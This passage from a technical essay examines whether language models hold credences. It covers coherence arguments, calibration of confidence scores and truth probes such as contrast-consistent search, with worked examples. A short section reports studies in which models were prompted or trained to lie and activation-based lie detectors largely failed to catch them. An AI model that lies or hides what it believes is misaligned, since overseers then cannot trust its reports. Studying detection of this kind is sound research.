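Fine-tuning can change this, because if people reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states may acquire the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues then apply James Joyce's argument for coherence in numerical credences. Suppose a model has incoherent credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would be closer to the truth whether the claim is true or false, since the total squared error would fall from 0.45 to 0.405 if it is true and from 0.65 to 0.605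 if it is false. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is closer to the truth in every case, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

The claim about function is the weak point. Human raters reward answers they believe are true, but also answers that are concise or helpful, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that this may not connect models to truth closely enough. They also point out that a fine-tuned model faces conflicting demands to be coherent and to model text that is sometimes incoherent, so a contradiction in its output may be a failure of coherence or an accurate model of incoherent text. To separate these, they trained a model from scratch on data whose incoherence they controlled, and its probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the data. They think this largely supports the view that norms of rationality affect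 models, but a system that only modelled its data would behave the same way.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) makes some logical consistency a condition of having beliefs. On that view, a model with wildly inconsistent answers would have no beliefs, rather than irrational ones. Andrews recommends testing a model's consistency within one role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree.

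People who use a model's stated probabilities have a reason to want them to be coherent, whatever kind of beliefs the model has. Someone who acts on any claim with a probability above one half would act on both a claim and its negation if the model gave them 0.7 and 0.6. But Joyce's argument applies to the model itself only if it has numerical credences. The accuracy arguments about comparisons support weaker requirements, so if a model only ranks claims by likelihood, a claim and its negation whose probabilities don't sum to one may show a fault in the numbers the tester asked for rather than in the model's beliefs.

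## Scores checked against known answers

Besides checking a model's numbers for consistency, a researcher who knows which statements are true can use that knowledge to turn any score into a probability, whether the score comes from a tournament of answers or from a probe.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

Suppose a model gives five statements scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are true. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the outcomes in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

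*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) calculates AUROC, the chance that a true item scores higher than a false one, by comparing every true item with every false one. Each pair counts as 1 if the true item scores higher, one half if the two tie, and 0 otherwise, and AUROC is the average. Three true and two false statements make six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly but scores the third statement, which is false, above the second, which is true, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

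A strictly increasing change of scale leaves the result for every pair as it was, so AUROC stays the same. The Brier score, here the average squared error, does change. So does the expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts items into bins by their scores and compares the average score in each bin with the share of items that are true. With n items in a bin and N in total,

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share true − average score|.

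The table shows the effect of squaring the five scores. It uses two bins for the ECE, one for scores up to 0.5 and one for higher scores. The last row gives the result of isotonic regression, a method explained below.

| Scores | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.190 | 0.10 |
| Squared: 0.25, 0.36, 0.49, 0.64, 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.176 | 0.13 |
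| Isotonic: 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.100 | 0 |

Squaring improves the Brier score but worsens the ECE, though the ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin for all five statements, squaring would lower the ECE from 0.10 to 0.09.

### Three ways to fit the numbers

Platt scaling puts each score s through a logistic curve,

1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b))),

and chooses a and b to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. If a is positive, the curve is strictly increasing, so AUROC is exactly the same afterwards, as *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out. Among the truth probes tested in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), the best calibrated was one that used Platt scaling. The drawback is that a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot correct every kind of error.

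Binning divides the scores into intervals and replaces each score with the share of true items in its interval. It makes no assumption about the shape of the curve, but all scores in an interval become tied, and neighbouring intervals can end up in the wrong order. If each of the five statements had its own interval, 0.6 would become 1 and 0.7 would become 0.

Isotonic regression rules out such reversals. Of all the maps that never decrease as the score rises, it finds the one with the smallest squared error. The usual algorithm is called "pool adjacent violators":

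1. Write down the outcomes in order of score: 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. Look for a place where the numbers fall. The second is higher than the third, so replace both with their average: 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
3. Look again, and stop when the numbers no longer fall anywhere.

The second and third statements are now tied, and so are the fourth and fifth. The model had wrongly ranked the third above the second, so removing that ranking raises AUROC on these five statements to 5.5/6. On new statements, the same ties would discard correct rankings along with mistaken ones. The algorithm also uses the order of the original scores but not their size, so scores of 0.01 to 0.05 would have given the same result.

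Isotonic regression tends to overfit when there are few labels, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes. In the example, any new statement scoring 0.8 or more would get a probability of 1 based on two items.

None of these methods makes the numbers coherent. If a researcher calibrates three mutually exclusive answers separately, their probabilities need not sum to 1. She can divide each by their total, but *Beyond ECE* warns that this may change how answers to different questions rank against each other. Suppose the first answer to one question has a calibrated probability of 0.6 and its rivals total 0.6, while the first answer to another question has 0.5 and its rivals total 0.3. Division changes the 0.6 to 0.5 and the 0.5 to 0.625, reversing their order.

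### Better calibration, worse ranking

The clearest evidence that calibration can harm ranking comes from long answers. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, gave more than 50 models tasks such as multiplying matrices and predicting a program's output. Each task had a single correct solution, so a computer could mark every entry. They compared three ways of putting the models' confidence on a scale from 0 to 1: standardising the scores and applying a logistic curve, min-max scaling, and binning. Binning gave the lowest ECE for single entries and whole lines, but it lowered AUROC.

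The low ECE is partly a result of the method, because binning replaces each score with a frequency, and the ECE compares scores with frequencies of the same kind. But Amit and colleagues set the frequencies on one part of the data and measured the error on another, so the ECE was still a real test.

Amit and colleagues found a similar trade-off between kinds of model. Reasoning models prompted to think step by step had a median ECE about 21% lower than that of ordinary models, but their AUROC was also about 12% lower. Their better calibration seems to come from their higher accuracy, since reasoning had no significant effect on calibration after allowing for accuracy.

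Isotonic regression can have much smaller drawbacks. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 23,391 answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, gave to olympiad mathematics problems. Its average confidence was 79%, but 52% of the answers were right. They fitted each map on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
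|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.722 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.720 |

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same number, here 4.35. It can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, which may be why the average confidence only fell to 0.58. Isotonic regression almost removed the calibration error and left the ranking nearly intact. This made a cut-off of 0.7 more reliable. Before isotonic regression, three quarters of the answers had a confidence of at least 0.7, and 59% of those were right. Afterwards, only 14% reached 0.7, but 91% of those were right.

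A forecaster who gave every answer the same probability, 0.518, would have an ECE of about zero, a Brier score of 0.250 and an AUROC of 0.5. The model's stated confidence had a worse Brier score than this uninformative forecast, although it ranked the answers much better. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a score is informative. Jiang and colleagues also tested Gemma 4 31B on mathematics and biology. Isotonic regression cut its ECE from about 0.44 to less than 0.01 on both, but its AUROC was still only 0.53 or 0.54.

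### Probes and stated confidence on the same questions

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured ranking and calibration for probes as well as for stated confidence. They asked three small open-weight models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, before they answered it. To find the right figure, they sampled 100 answers to each question and counted how many were correct. Because the result is a fraction rather than simply true or false, they used Spearman correlation in place of AUROC. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. These are the results for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge:

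| Model | Spearman: stated | Stated + isotonic | Probe | Brier: stated | Stated + isotonic | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 |

Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score for all three models and left the ranking unchanged. For Olmo and Qwen, the probe did better than stated confidence on both measures, even after stated confidence was recalibrated. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence ranked the questions slightly better than the probe did.

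The two measures sometimes conflict. On harder mathematics problems, the probe for gpt-oss-20b ranked questions better than stated confidence did (0.54 against 0.36) but had a slightly worse Brier score (0.022 against 0.019). On SimpleQA, which asks obscure factual questions, isotonic regression improved the Brier score of Qwen's stated confidence from 0.47 to 0.03, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.04. Qwen gets about 3% of these questions right, so a forecast of 3% for every question would also have had a very good Brier score.

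Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, judge confidence by the decisions it would lead to. Suppose someone uses a model's answer only if its confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns nothing. With these payoffs, she should use the answer exactly when its probability of being right is at least t. Averaged over all values of t, a confidence of s earns s if the answer is right and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

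s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s),

which is highest when s equals p. The rule is therefore strictly proper, like the Brier score, but much harsher on overconfidence: a wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.99 scores −3.6.

Wu and colleagues used isotonic regression to recalibrate five models on SimpleQA, with 1,000 questions for fitting and 1,000 for testing. Expected calibration error fell from between 61% and 89% to between 1.5% and 6%. The average decision score rose from between −3.9 and −0.7 to between 0 and 0.03. Always abstaining would score 0, so recalibration mostly prevented losses. Llama 3.3 gets about 19% of these questions right, and its recalibrated confidence scored 0.024, slightly more than the 0.020 it would score by giving every answer a confidence of 0.19.

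Recalibration needed few labels. For gpt-oss-120b, 50 labelled questions reduced the ECE to about 6%, the same as 1,000 did. With only 10, the ECE was still 24%.

### The base-rate objection

A calibrated score of 0.80 means that about 80% of the items with that score in one dataset were true. That percentage depends on which items the researcher collected, so it is not necessarily the model's own credence.

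Suppose 40% of true statements and 10% of false ones get a high score. A high score is then four times as common among true statements as among false ones, so it multiplies the odds of truth by 4. Consider two sets of 1,000 statements:

| Statements that are true | True with a high score | False with a high score | Share true among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |

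True statements get the same spread of scores in both sets, as do false ones, so AUROC is the same. Yet calibration turns the same high score into 0.80 in one set and 0.31 in the other. If the model has a credence that gold is denser than lead, that credence shouldn't depend on which other statements the researcher tested.

Yang and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. The model gpt-oss-20b gets 3.9% of SimpleQA questions right and 95.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A probe trained on SimpleQA had a Brier score of 0.85 on GSM8K, almost as bad as the score of about 0.88 it would have got by forecasting 3.9% for every question. The change of subject can't be the whole explanation, because the same probe scored 0.57 on TriviaQA, another factual test, where the model is right 65% of the time. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.10 there. Yang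 and colleagues report only Brier scores for these transfers, so the SimpleQA probe may still have ranked the questions well. If it did, new labels would be enough to correct its scale.

A new set of problems can change more than the share of true items. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a map from a model's token probabilities to how often its repeated answers agreed. When the mathematics problems changed, the fitted numbers did worse than the raw probabilities, which suggests that the relation between token probabilities and agreement had changed.

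Calibration could misdescribe a model's beliefs even if every dataset had the same share of true statements, because models, like people, may be overconfident. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of 100 claims, and 60 of them are true. Calibration replaces 0.95 with 0.60, which is a better forecast but a worse description of what the model believes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related criticism of probes trained on labelled facts: the labels may not match what the model knows, since its training may not have covered the subject of a statement.

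### When a calibrated score might be a credence

The best reply is that calibration is only part of the case. If the same map worked across many datasets with different shares of true statements, its success would be hard to dismiss as a fact about any one dataset. If the resulting numbers also predicted what the model did, they would play much of the role that credences play in people.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives some evidence of such stability. They trained a probe for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA and GSM8K together, then tested it on SimpleQA. The model's accuracy on the two training sets averages about 80%, and forecasting 80% for every SimpleQA question would give a Brier score of about 0.58. The probe scored 0.07, so its forecasts were much lower on these harder questions, even though it had not been trained on them. Mixed training helped less consistently on general exams.

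Models' behaviour provides evidence too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence from the probabilities they gave to the options in multiple-choice questions, and calibrated it on 1,000 questions. They then let the models abstain on another 1,000. Confidence predicted abstention far better than other factors, such as how easy it was to find relevant information. The researchers also changed one model's activations directly. It abstained less when they pushed the activations towards a high-confidence pattern, and more when they pushed them the other way. They left out a fifth model because it abstained only 4% of the time.

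This is good evidence that the models use something like confidence, but it supports a ranking of confidence more than a numerical scale. If a model abstains below a fixed threshold, squaring all the scores and the threshold leaves its choices unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues came closer to testing the scale when they told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, and varied that threshold. Confidence still guided abstention. Evidence for the numbers themselves would require a model to start abstaining when its calibrated confidence fell below the stated threshold.

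Another test is whether a model abstains when the penalty for a wrong answer is too high for its credence. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 0.80. A model with a credence of 0.80 should answer when the penalty is three points and abstain when it is five. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty and found that models mostly kept answering when it was high, even when their stated confidence was informative enough to show that they should abstain. Their credences may be higher than the numbers they state, or training may simply have made them reluctant to abstain.

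Calibration might even move the scores away from what guides a model's choices. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models chose whether to stand by an earlier answer or abstain, and their reported confidence was more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was right. Fitting the scores to the labels is the way to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, but fitting them to the model's choices may be a better way to estimate its credence.

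## Probes that read an order from a model's activations

A linear truth probe computes a score for each statement and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. The scores rank the statements, but the size of the numbers depends on how the researcher fits the probe.

### From an activation to a number

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a statement produces the activation h = (0.5, −1, 2), and the probe has weights w = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) and a constant b = 0.1.

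1. Multiply the matching entries and add up the results: w · h = 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.3.
2. Add the constant, which gives a score of 0.4.
3. Apply the logistic function: 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.60.

Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten changes the score to 4 and the reading to 0.98. The table includes two more statements, with scores of 0.2 and −0.3.

| Original score | Original reading | Reading after multiplying by ten |
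|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The ranking is the same in both columns because it depends only on the direction of w, not on its length. Changing the constant doesn't affect the ranking either, but it can change the verdicts. Adding 1 to the original constant would raise the readings to 0.80, 0.77 and 0.67, so the probe would classify the third statement as true instead of false.

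The scores contain slightly more information than an order. The gap between the first two scores is 0.2 and the next gap is 0.5, and the ratio of these gaps stays 2 to 5 even if the length of w or the value of b changes. Ratios of temperature differences are likewise the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the method doesn't guarantee that equal gaps along the truth direction correspond to equal differences in the model's confidence.

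### What sets the scale

Logistic regression fits a probe by searching for the weights and constant that give the lowest average loss. The loss for a reading of p is −ln p if the statement is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. If the first statement in the table is true, a reading of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51 and a reading of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02.

If a probe scores every true training statement above zero and every false one below, scaling up its weights and constant always lowers the loss, so no finite scale is best. Similarly, no finite gap in Bradley–Terry scores is best for a judge that never makes a mistake. This happens often with probes, because if the activations have more entries than there are training statements, some direction almost always separates the statements labeled true from those labeled false, even when the labels are random.

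Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on long weight vectors, such as (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In a simple case, all true statements lie at +1 along the truth direction and an equal number of false ones all lie at −1. With λ = 0.1, the best-fitting probe gives the true statements a reading of 0.84. With λ = 0.001, it gives them 0.995, even though the activations are the same.

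The readings also depend on the labels. If 5% of the labels on each side were wrong and there were no penalty, the best reading for the statements at +1 would be 0.95. The share of true statements also affects the readings, because when the constant is not penalized, the average reading on the training statements always equals the share labelled true.

The loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, but it scores the probe, not the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices from the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of whatever the uncle says, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions without matching them. A probe could likewise extract accurate probabilities from activations that the language model uses differently.

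*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a probe for answers to factual questions still ranked answers usefully on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but that its probability scale did not transfer. This is to be expected if the scale comes from the fitting.

### Probes that only rank

Some probes give scores that are not on a probability scale. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studies language models that write by refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. The probe's direction is the average activation for successful attempts at a problem minus the average for failed ones, and an attempt's score is its projection on that direction. The paper evaluates the probe by its AUROC among attempts at the same problem, which depends only on the order of the scores.

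Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a ranking directly. For each mathematics problem, they sampled many solutions from a Qwen3 model and marked them right or wrong. A small network then read the activations at the end of each reasoning step and gave the whole solution a score. For a correct solution with score sᵢ and an incorrect one with score sⱼ, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a match that the correct solution won, so it depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss never compares solutions to different problems, so a solution that scores 3 on one problem is not necessarily more likely to be right than a solution that scores 2 on another.

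Li and Zhu used the scores to choose the best of eight solutions. In 15 of 16 settings, their network matched or beat a text-reading network more than 25 times its size. A version of their network that read only text ranked solutions barely better than chance.

A probe may rank answers well by relying on superficial features. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four sampled answers to each question. On the 39 test questions that had both right and wrong answers among the four, it chose a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line chose a right one 35 times. In a second test, the probe succeeded 27 times out of 32 and the simple selector 24 times, but the test was too small to show a real difference.

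### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes need labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the researchers tried to find a truth direction without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for each version.
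2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word comes last.
3. Apply a linear probe with a logistic function to both versions. Call the readings p⁺ and p⁻.
4. Choose the weights and constant that minimize the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two readings sum to 1, which would be true of a probe that output 0.5 for everything. The second term rules out such a probe by requiring the smaller reading to be close to zero.

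| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The second term also makes the method unsuitable for measuring credences. If a model had credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in a statement and its negation, a probe that read them correctly would have a higher loss than one that read 0.99 and 0.01. In the power-cut example, a probe that correctly read the credences in the three causes (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25) and in their negations would have an average loss of 0.115. A probe that read 0 for every cause and 1 for every negation would have a loss of zero, even though one of the causes must be the true one, because the loss compares each statement only with its own negation. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could at best reveal yes-or-no beliefs.

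The CCS loss doesn't distinguish truth from falsity, because swapping the two readings leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues report whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy, so a probe's reported accuracy can never be below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could show which reading means "true" without labels. This makes sense because a conjunction is never more likely than either of its parts.

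On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correction for a bias towards one answer. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This was good evidence that activations can contain information missing from the output. However, a standard statistical method that finds the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired activations nearly matched CCS's average, at 70.1%, so the consistency requirement may have contributed little.

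### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a model from 2023. They began with Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method, which trains probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Probes trained on the other subjects classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. The training statements contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", to test the probes. Accuracy on these was only 37% to 41%. After they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, it rose to between 53% and 60%.

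The results below 50% must reflect a wrong order, not just a badly placed threshold. About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that ranked them perfectly would be right about half the time even with the worst possible threshold. The later results, between 53% and 60%, could in principle combine a better order with a bad threshold, because accuracy alone does not distinguish ranking errors from threshold errors.

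A probe can reverse the order of true and false sentences. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the sentence would be true without the word "not" and −1 if it would be false. If the training data contains only sentences without negation, the two entries are always equal, so the data cannot show which one matters. A probe that adds the first entry to twice the second gives these sentences 3 if they are true and −3 if they are false. But it gives negated sentences −1 if they are true and 1 if they are false.

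CCS did no better on simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. The average readings in those layers were 0.97 and 0.99 for sentences without "not", and 0.04 and 0.01 for sentences with it, although about half of each kind were true.

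### Why the constraint does not single out truth

Better data might have solved the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a more general objection. Suppose a probe detects whether a sentence is both true and commonly believed. The probability that a sentence has both properties and the probability that it lacks at least one always sum to 1, so this probe can satisfy the constraint just as well as a probe that detects truth. The same holds if "commonly believed" is replaced with any other property.

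*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves the stronger result that, in CCS, every division of questions into two groups, however arbitrary, corresponds to a probe with the lowest possible loss. If h is 1 for questions in the first group and 0 for the others, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term of the loss [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The second term is also zero because one of the readings is always 0.

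The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can draw every such division, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on models including Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes distinguished perfectly between the two words instead. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes mostly learned her opinion. When the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, still learned her opinion on the topic that her views concerned.

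Alice's opinion is harder to exclude, because her beliefs can be as coherent as the truth. Adding more axioms of probability to the loss would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but not the credences of a coherent character. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead proposes a different normalization, meant to remove prominent distractions before the search begins. That could help with particular distractions, but features other than truth would still fit the constraint.

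### Truth directions in later models

Probes handled negation better on newer models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the earlier failures to the language models rather than the probes. The researchers trained probes on sentences without negation about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on conjunctions and disjunctions, though they did better on conjunctions for half of the topics.

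"Success" here means only an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe that ranked negated statements slightly better than chance would count. AUROC also doesn't depend on the constant, unlike Levinstein and Herrmann's measure. The study does show that the probes found a direction already present in the trained model's activations. On statements about animals, their AUROC was 1.0 with the trained Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

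Probes have had more trouble with role-play and deliberate lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on the 8,916 responses they collected. Many failed, especially at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

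Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether probes could detect lies. Among 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters that were prompted to lie, detection improved with capability. Cooney then tested detection on 13 models that had learned to lie in training and whose written reasoning revealed what they believed. Both types of activation probe did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support highly confident claims about what models believe.

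Another problem is that a probe for truth has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, even if the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* instead uses a probe with more than two classes. A comparative account of belief could make a similar change by allowing pairs that the model does not rank.

### Contrast-consistent ranking

Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adapted CCS to rankings in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*. They trained probes to find how a model orders items, such as countries by size, without giving the probes the right order. They tried several kinds of training objective.

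The simplest version puts both items in one prompt, such as "Is Russia more in terms of size than Canada?", adds "Yes" or "No", and applies the original CCS loss. This takes a lot of compute because the model must process every pair. The answers can also form a cycle.

**Pairs of separate items.** The model processes one item at a time, in sentences such as "The size of Canada is [blank]". The probe gives each item a score f between 0 and 1, and the loss for items A and B is

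min(max(0, f(A) − f(B) + m), max(0, f(B) − f(A) + m)).

The margin m was 0.2, so the loss is zero if the two scores differ by at least 0.2, regardless of which score is higher. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is 0.1. A single pair gives no information about the right order, so the method relies on one direction in the activations separating many pairs at once.

**Triplets.** A third item, C, is the anchor. The loss is zero when the distances from C's score to A's and B's scores differ by at least the margin. This uses the sizes of the gaps as well as the order. If A, C and B have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, C is equally far from both and the loss is 0.2. Squaring the scores to get 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01 keeps their order but reduces the loss to zero.

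An **ordinal regression** probe gives each item one reading per rank, indicating whether the item reaches at least that rank. With four items, all four should reach the first rank, three the second, two the third and one the fourth. The loss is computed over the whole list, and it pushes each reading towards 0 or 1 and the sums of the readings at the four ranks towards 4, 3, 2 and 1.

In the last three versions, the objective sets the scale of the scores. For instance, with a margin of 0.2, at most five scores strictly between 0 and 1 can all be far enough apart, so a longer list cannot reach zero loss on every pair. The spacing of the scores therefore depends on the margin and the length of the list as well as on anything in the model.

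Stoehr and colleagues used six datasets. Three test knowledge of facts or word meanings, and the other three give the necessary information in the prompt.

| Dataset | Rankings | Average number of items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic facts | 2 | 6.0 | Numbers by size |
| Adjectives | 38 | 4.5 | "Small", "tiny" and "microscopic" by intensity |
| Wikipedia lists | 69 | 9.2 | Countries by size |
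| Synthetic contexts | 2 | 6.0 | People by wealth |
| Product reviews | 805 | 5.0 | Reviews by how favourable they are |
| News articles | 362 | 7.5 | People and organisations by importance in the article |

The probes often ranked items better than prompting did for two small models, DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). The triplet version did best on average. The gap was narrower for MPT-7B, which is more than 50 times as large, and the probes did about as well as prompting or better. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that larger models reason better when prompted, so the probes' advantage might shrink further in today's much larger models.

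The scoring is also lenient. The probe's output does not show which end of its ranking is the top, so Stoehr and colleagues count A, B, C and C, B, A as the same ranking and report the better direction. If the better direction is chosen separately for each ranking, a random ordering gets about 69% of pairs right on average for four items and about 66% for five. An accuracy of 70% would then be only slightly above chance for lists of those lengths. Prompting is scored the same way, so this does not make the comparison between the two methods unfair.

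Stoehr and colleagues also trained each probe on some rankings and tested it on others. The probes transferred best between similar rankings, such as different sets of adjectives, and did nearly as well as probes trained with labels. Stoehr and colleagues think the objection from Farquhar and colleagues matters less for their own method because they mainly want accurate rankings. That reply works for sorting countries, but measuring beliefs also requires knowing whose ranking the probe has found.

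### What a version for likelihood would need

A ranking of countries by size orders quantities rather than propositions, so it is not a comparative belief. To adapt the method, a researcher would have to make several changes, including replacing the countries with propositions such as "the cause was A" and "the cause was B or C", and ranking them by likelihood instead of size.

First, it would have to be clear which end of the ranking is the more likely one. If someone's ranking fits a probability function, the reversed ranking is also complete, transitive and quasi-additive. Only de Finetti's axioms about the certain and impossible events rule it out. Including a tautology and a contradiction among the propositions would therefore fix the direction without any labels about the power cut.

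The loss would also have to use the logical relations between propositions. Let C be incompatible with both A and B. Quasi-additivity requires the two differences

f(A) − f(B) and f("A or C") − f("B or C")

to have the same sign, so the loss could penalize a negative product. The probe in the opening power-cut example would pass, although its readings are not probabilities, because the differences are 0.1 and 0.02 and their product is positive. With five or more causes, it would need further terms for finite cancellation.

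The margin loss also handles ties badly because it pushes the scores of every two items apart. It would impose a ranking on 100 lottery tickets even if the model treated them all as equally likely. A suitable loss would have to allow ties, and perhaps missing comparisons, while still penalizing a probe that gives every item the same score.

The objection to CCS would apply even with these changes. Suppose that each past news report about power cuts attributes them to exactly one cause. The number of reports that name A or C as the cause is then the number for A plus the number for C, so a probe that detected how often reports name each cause would satisfy quasi-additivity. A probe that detected Alice's credences would satisfy it too. The researcher would still need to show that the language model uses the ranking as its own.

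Labels could help if they came from the model's comparisons rather than from the facts. Shrivastava and colleagues collected such comparisons by asking models which answer they were surer of. One could train a probe on these choices with Li and Zhu's loss, replacing the correct solution with the answer the model chose. If the probe then predicted the model's choices about new questions, including those where the model's confidence was misplaced, it would be tracking something closer to the model's own ranking than a probe trained on truth. Nobody seems to have published such a probe.

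The closest existing work is Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They showed models two texts and a sentence such as "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice 1", then repeated this with "Choice 2" at the end. After removing the average activation for each ending, they took the difference d between the two activations and fitted the probability of the first choice as

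1 / (1 + e^(−w · d)).

The formula has no constant term, so the probabilities of the two choices always sum to 1, whether or not the model is coherent.

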